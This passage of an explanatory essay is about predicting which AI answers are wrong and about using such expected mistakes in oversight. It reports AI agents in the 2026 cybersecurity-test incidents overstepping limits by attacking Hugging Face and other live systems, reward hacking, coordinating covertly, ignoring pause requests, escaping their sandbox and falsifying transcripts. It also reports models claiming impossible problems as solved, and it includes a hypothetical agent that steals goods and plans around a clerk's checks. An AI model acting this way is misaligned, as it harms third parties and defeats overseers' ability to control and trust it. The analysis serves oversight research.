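The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong and above the cutoff, and the second is the share that are right and above it. For d = 1.41, the cutoff is 1.13, and about 61% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right answers lie above it.

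| AUROC | Errors among the 200 checked answers | Share of all errors found | Error rate among the 800 unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 30 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.71 (o1, new benchmarks) | 63 | 42% | 11% |
| 0.75 (average, new benchmarks) | 71 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.81 (average, new tasks) | 84 | 56% | 8% |
| 0.84 (average, familiar material) | 91 | 61% | 7% |
| 1.00 (perfect sorting) | 150 | 100% | 0% |

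With an assessor as good as ADeLe's on familiar material, the checker finds three times as many errors as they would by checking at random. The gain is smaller on new benchmarks, but the checker still finds more than twice as many. These numbers assume that the checker recognizes every error and that risk scores follow two normal distributions, which real scores won't do exactly. Two assessors with the same AUROC can also differ in how many errors they place at the very top of the list.

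The unchecked answers are safer than before, but at an AUROC of 0.84 they still include 59 errors, all of which the assessor rated as relatively low risks. If these are the most harmful errors, the checker may have spent the time on answers that mattered less. A sensible checker would therefore also consider how much harm each possible error would do.

### Rising abilities and the limits of the scales

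Assessors have to keep up with the systems they predict. An analysis from August 2026 combined the 18 ADeLe scales into ten groups and plotted the abilities of 21 language models against their release dates. The best models' abilities rose steadily in every group, mostly in a straight line. Between 2023 and 2024, the models overtook good pupils aged 13 to 14 wherever a comparison was possible. In every group, at least one model has now passed level 5, so it should succeed on more than half of the questions at that level if their other demands are no higher.

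The highest rating in the current set of questions is also 5, so scores above 5 are extrapolations, and the ratings can't separate a hard question from a much harder one if both get a 5. This matters more for prediction than for measuring progress, because the strongest models' remaining errors may be on these top-rated questions, which the scales don't yet divide. The analysis also covers only text questions that models answered without tools, and it leaves out some important model families, including Claude. Adding strong models could only raise the line of best results. Leaving out tools and long practical tasks is more serious, because a system may have weaknesses there that written questions don't reveal.

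The steady rise in every group is mild evidence that no broad ability will stay weak forever. It is much less informative about narrow weaknesses. A Go program's average strength could rise for years while it still misjudged rings of stones, and a language model's score for everyday knowledge could rise while it still recommended walking to the car wash.

Very uneven systems are also harder to profile correctly. Suppose a question demands level 4 in law and level 3 in arithmetic, and a model is very good at law but can hardly calculate. It fails because of the arithmetic. But law is the higher demand, so the method counts the failure against the model's legal ability and doesn't use the question to measure its arithmetic. The profile can therefore make an uneven model look more even than it is. The random forest avoids this problem because it uses all of a question's demands together.

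### Why knowing where an error is likely does not correct it

The evidence shows that we can partly predict which answers a model will get wrong. This is enough to correct the model's overconfidence, as it was with the multiplication program that reported 99% confidence in every result.

Correcting the answers themselves is harder. In the example with an AUROC of 0.84, only 91 of the 200 riskiest answers are wrong, so an answer in this group is more likely to be right than wrong. If the questions have four options and a user replaces each of the 200 answers with a random choice from the other three, the number of correct answers drops from 109 to about 30.

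Questions with only two options are an exception, because predicting that an answer is wrong also identifies the right one. Reversing an answer improves expected accuracy only if that particular answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. In the same example, about 67 of the 1,000 answers meet this condition, of which 45 are wrong and 22 are right. Reversing them all adds a net 23 correct answers and raises the model's accuracy from 85% to about 87%. The model's answers, as well as its confidence, would then be inefficient, since someone who knows nothing about the subject could improve the answers.

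When a question has more than two options, a user who knows the model's answer is wrong needs further information to find the right one, such as which wrong option similar models tend to choose or the direction of a known bias. For an open question, such as a medical dose or the cause of a software fault, ruling out one answer leaves nearly as many possibilities. The assessor can prompt the user to consult a doctor or a programmer, who must then find the right answer independently.

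## Using expected mistakes in oversight

A person who knows what mistakes an AI system tends to make can watch for them while it works. An overseer might use this knowledge to correct the system's answers, or to catch an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) doing something nobody asked for. This works only under four conditions:

1. The overseer expects the mistake.
2. The overseer recognises the mistake when the system makes it.
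3. The system's task passes through the domain in which it makes such mistakes.
4. The system still has the weakness.

All four conditions held for the amateur who beat KataGo using rings of stones. He knew what the program would misjudge, could see a ring on the board, could steer the game towards one, and faced a program that still had the flaw. Overseers can seldom steer a system towards its known mistakes, because users choose the tasks and the system determines how to carry them out.

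### Recognising a wrong answer

People can expect mistakes and still miss them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied which questions language models get wrong and whether people notice in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. Some had been trained only to continue a text, while others had also been trained to follow instructions, in some cases using human ratings.

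| Task | Questions | What the researchers used as a measure of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | number of carried digits | 24427 + 7120 |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | number of letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting) |
| Geography | 2,341 | how little known the city is | the largest city less than 98 km from Altea |
| Science | 1,544 | people's ratings | what light does when it shines through a diamond |
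| Transforming information | 730 | length of the text and amount of change | listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order |

The researchers put each question in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. In a first survey, people estimated how hard the questions were, and the researchers converted these estimates into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scores 97.

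On average, the harder a question seemed to people, the less often the models answered it correctly. But the models also failed on questions that people found very easy. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. In other subjects, users could not pick out a set of questions easy enough to trust the models' answers without checking them.

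Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models avoided a question, for example by refusing or by writing something that wasn't an answer. The early models did this a lot, and GPT-4 hardly ever did. Suppose an early model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a later one answers 70 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The later model is more accurate, but its user has to spot almost three times as many wrong answers, whereas avoided questions are obvious. Models were also not much more likely to avoid harder questions, so avoidance gave little warning of where the errors were.

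In a second survey, people saw a model's answers and judged whether each one was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct. Their checking was dependable only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where they rarely made this mistake. Even when an anagram is hard to solve, anyone can check the answer by comparing the letters. By contrast, checking an answer about the largest city near Altea takes about as much knowledge as answering the question.

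People could also tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions, even though more of them were wrong. The participants were mostly not experts, so a geographer might have done better on the city questions. The survey is closer to a company having its ordinary staff check an AI system's work.

This second survey does not seem to have been repeated directly with newer models, so it is unclear how often people would accept a current model's wrong answers. Several later studies do confirm some of the findings about the models themselves. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark of simple tasks, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions and checked each remaining error by hand. On one benchmark, this cleaning reduced the average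 number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Faults in the benchmark had therefore caused 82% of the apparent errors, and an overseer who trusted the original answer key would mostly have raised false alarms. On another benchmark, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

Models are also still sensitive to small changes in wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that includes reworded versions of each instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%.

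Recent models also still refuse too rarely. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested several, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, and reports that models can notice that a problem is impossible and still present it as solved, much as Wu and colleagues reported for SaliTrap. An engineer would catch this by checking whether the problem makes sense, but not by reading only the final answer.

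### Whether the task passes through the weak domain

Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's stock records and misreads one in ten handwritten delivery notes, in a way that a warehouse clerk would notice. The agent then starts to divert goods and has to enter some handwritten notes to cover this up. If it makes a visible error with probability p on each note, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one visible error over n notes is

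1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.1, the clerk has something to notice 65% of the time with ten notes, but only 19% of the time with two. Reaching 95% takes 29 notes.

A misread note gives the clerk a reason to compare the note with the goods on the shelf, and that comparison can reveal a theft. The misreading itself isn't evidence of theft, because the agent misreads notes just as often when it works honestly. If the agent handles 1,000 notes a day, the clerk has about 100 such comparisons to make. The error also has to come before the goods leave the building. If they leave after the fourth note, the chance of a visible error by then is 34%.

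Errors are often correlated. An agent might read most suppliers' handwriting perfectly and one supplier's hardly at all. The table shows the chance of noticing at least one error under different assumptions. In every row except the third, the agent misreads 10% of notes on average.

| Assumption | 2 notes | 10 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, and the clerk notices all of them | 19% | 65% |
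| Independent errors, and the clerk notices half of them | 10% | 40% |
| The agent uses software that lowers its error rate to 1% | 2% | 10% |
| In half of all tasks it misreads 20% of notes, in the other half none | 18% | 45% |
| In a tenth of all tasks it misreads every note, in the others none | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, a longer task doesn't help the clerk at all, because the first note already settles whether there will be errors. An overseer who knows only the average error rate cannot tell this case from the one in the first row.

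In the third row, the agent reads handwriting as badly as before, but its tools keep the errors out of the stock records. An overseer therefore has to test a system with the tools it will have at work. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools, so their findings on addition may not hold for a current model with a calculator, even if the underlying model still makes the same mistakes.

The agent could also give the notes to another language model or to a person. Another model may not help much, because different models make many of the same errors. A person would read the notes better, but would see part of what the agent was doing and might ask about it.

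An agent that can identify its own weakness can plan around it, for example by diverting only goods that come with printed notes. If it cuts the number of handwritten notes from ten to two, the clerk's chance falls from 65% to 19%. But this leaves the agent fewer deliveries to choose from, and a clerk who knows it has trouble with handwriting may wonder why it suddenly prefers print. The agent also has to judge its own ability accurately. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, and a system that overestimates how well it reads handwriting has no reason to avoid it. Overseers shouldn't count on this overconfidence lasting, since better-calibrated models would be more useful to customers and developers are working on them.

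### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. Several organisations published accounts of the incidents that summer. The accounts cover only a few unplanned cases and were often written by the organisation responsible for the test, but they show how people discovered the behaviour and how much of it they had expected.

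In the largest incident, at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

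| Incident | What brought it to light | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in OpenAI's own systems | a security alert on 19 July | first unauthorised message between agents on 12 May |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring for unusual activity | within days |
| Claude models at three organisations | Anthropic's review of old test runs | up to three months later |
| Agents in AISI's test | unusual data transfers on 28 July | contained within about an hour of discovery |

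No overseer in these cases caught the agents by waiting for a mistake they were known to make. Three of the four discoveries came from general monitoring, which looks for anything unusual and needs no theory of how a particular model fails. The fourth came from a search that Anthropic started because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with flagging the intrusion. OpenAI learned partly by accident how far its agents had gone. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

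In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed agents using the unauthorised message board and the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. Recognising a mistake is of little use if the person who recognises it can't stop the system or doesn't think it necessary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

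Such behaviour is hard to find by reading records. Anthropic's staff looked through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The records can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and these systems missed some of the falsified passages. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the request because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves.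 Other security teams can now expect this failure and have a suitable model ready.

### How much of the behaviour anyone had predicted

The general kind of behaviour was well known. The agents were trying to get a good score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI points to an example from a decade ago, in which a program kept collecting the same targets in a boat race instead of finishing it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier recalls that he already had a name for such conduct, "genie behavior".

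To help an overseer, a forecast would have had to say beforehand which test, model or sort of task to watch, not just name a kind of behaviour. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast for these incidents. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors in the British case, including that it had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. But AISI drew up this list after the incident.

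In OpenAI's case, the information for a forecast did exist. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task (about 0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Someone with a list of the unsolved tasks could have predicted where most of the trouble would occur without knowing what form it would take. OpenAI found this pattern in hindsight, so it doesn't yet count as a successful prediction and still needs to be tested on the next set of tasks.

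The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, even though many were impossible because their writers had made an unintentional mistake. An agent that recognised its own limits would have stopped, so this result fits the earlier finding that models seldom avoid questions they cannot answer.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They had read the public description of the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had reached it in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check. Many agents already had the correct answer but continued the attack for days, which could not raise their score. They were therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to anyone who knew how the scoring worked, since that person could have told them to hand in the answer and stop.

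This error did not protect anyone. By METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scoring, so they would probably have done less damage if they had been right. In Anthropic's similar incidents, the test instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. A false belief about what is real can cause harm, unlike a misread delivery note, which is harmless and exposes the agent. An overseer who hopes to benefit from an AI system's mistakes therefore has to consider what the system will do because of them.

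The incident also shows that agents do delegate work to each other. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents searched for credentials while others looked for flaws or organised the rest, and together they reached goals that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability would not have reached alone. An overseer who had measured only what one agent could do would have underestimated the group. The agents also cooperated clumsily, undoing each other's work and ignoring requests to pause, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read.

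### How long a known weakness lasts

Known weaknesses usually don't last, because developers look for errors in order to fix them, and they have the strongest reason to fix those that embarrass them or drive away customers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began training its models to report broken or impossible tasks and stop, to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. If this training works, overseers will no longer be able to use the list of unsolved tasks to predict where agents will misbehave, but they will also have less need to, because agents will stop at impossible tasks instead of misbehaving.

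Suppose each new version of a model has a one in five chance of losing a certain weakness. After three versions, the chance that the weakness remains is 0.8³, or about 51%. The clerk who notices half of the agent's errors had a 40% chance of noticing at least one in ten notes. Three versions later, that chance is about 21%, but a clerk who hasn't heard about the updates will still believe it is 40%.

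The clerk can test whether the agent still misreads notes. If it still misread one in ten, it would read ten test notes correctly 35% of the time, but 50 only 0.5% of the time. Reading 50 notes correctly is therefore good evidence that the weakness has gone, provided the test notes resemble those the agent handles at work. The company would have to repeat the test after every update to the model or its tools.

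A patch may also change a weakness without removing it. Go programs trained against known attacks, for example, still lost to new ones. An overseer who tests only for the original mistake would conclude that the system had become reliable, leaving someone else to find the new version of the flaw.

The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then dismissed the suspicion. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated cases rather than a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models behave better, but they give an overseer reason to doubt that a mistake seen in one model will appear in the next.

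Publishing a weakness probably makes it disappear sooner, as may have happened with the car-wash question. Zhou and colleagues put their test data in a password-protected file to keep web scrapers from collecting it, and gave the password next to the file for human readers. This protects the questions but not the finding, which any developer can read. The agents' false belief about the scoring will also probably not last long, because OpenAI and METR have both written that the check did not exist.

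Keeping a weakness secret can harm users. If a medical assistant gets the doses of one drug wrong, doctors need to know, even if an overseer could learn something by keeping the error secret and watching for it. Secrecy is easier to defend for mistakes that harm nobody, such as an odd way of misreading certain handwriting. These mistakes may also last longer, since few customers complain about them. But when customers hardly notice a weakness, it is often because their tasks rarely expose it, so an overseer may also rarely see the mistakes that last longest.

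The overseer's best long-term advantage may be private information, such as a nurse's knowledge of the thermometer in room 4 or a clerk's count of the goods on a shelf. Retraining can't give the agent the clerk's count, but a camera in the warehouse would.

### Whether unevenness helps overseers

One view is that an uneven system is easier to oversee than one that is equally strong at everything, because people can still catch its mistakes in some areas. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The first system's errors are spread evenly, while the second's all fall in one group of 150 answers. A checker who has time for 150 answers and recognises every error will find about 15 of the first system's errors. They will find all 100 of the second's if they know which group to check, but only about 15 if they don't and pick answers at random.

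*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) provides some evidence that human oversight is most useful where a language model is weakest. It tested a procedure for doing social science with language models in which the work has to pass human checkpoints. The procedure greatly reduced critical failures compared with letting the model work without these constraints. The improvement was largest on a historical dataset that is rare in the published literature and follows unfamiliar conventions, where one would expect a language model to be weakest. The researchers call this result consistent with the idea, but note that they did not measure the model's weakness directly. A substantial share of the projects still failed on the hardest point, which was whether the study's design could support its causal claims.

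The opposing view is that unevenness misleads people more than it helps them. Someone who sees a system do something hard may stop checking the easy parts, like the user in Vafa and colleagues' hypothetical about a calculus model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of language models is hazardous where truth is critical.

People can also underestimate a system because of its failures, as in the July attack. Many of the agents were stuck on assigned tasks that they could not solve, and a test score recorded only that failure. Yet the same agents were running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios. OpenAI had checked the environment meant to contain them and considered it sound, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

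Which view is right in a given case depends mostly on who knows where the system is weak and who controls the task. A hospital that has tested an AI system on its own patients' records, knows which diagnoses it gets wrong, and sends those to a specialist benefits from the system's uneven abilities. The hospital controls which cases the system receives, and the specialist can recognise the error. Overseeing an agent that chooses its own approach is much harder. The agent can use tools or other agents for what it does badly, and may be strongest at something nobody has thought to test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in the British case, the person in charge of a software project rejected code that an agent had submitted to it. That person was a final safeguard only because the agent's plan happened to need human approval, and the agent could have chosen a plan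 that didn't.
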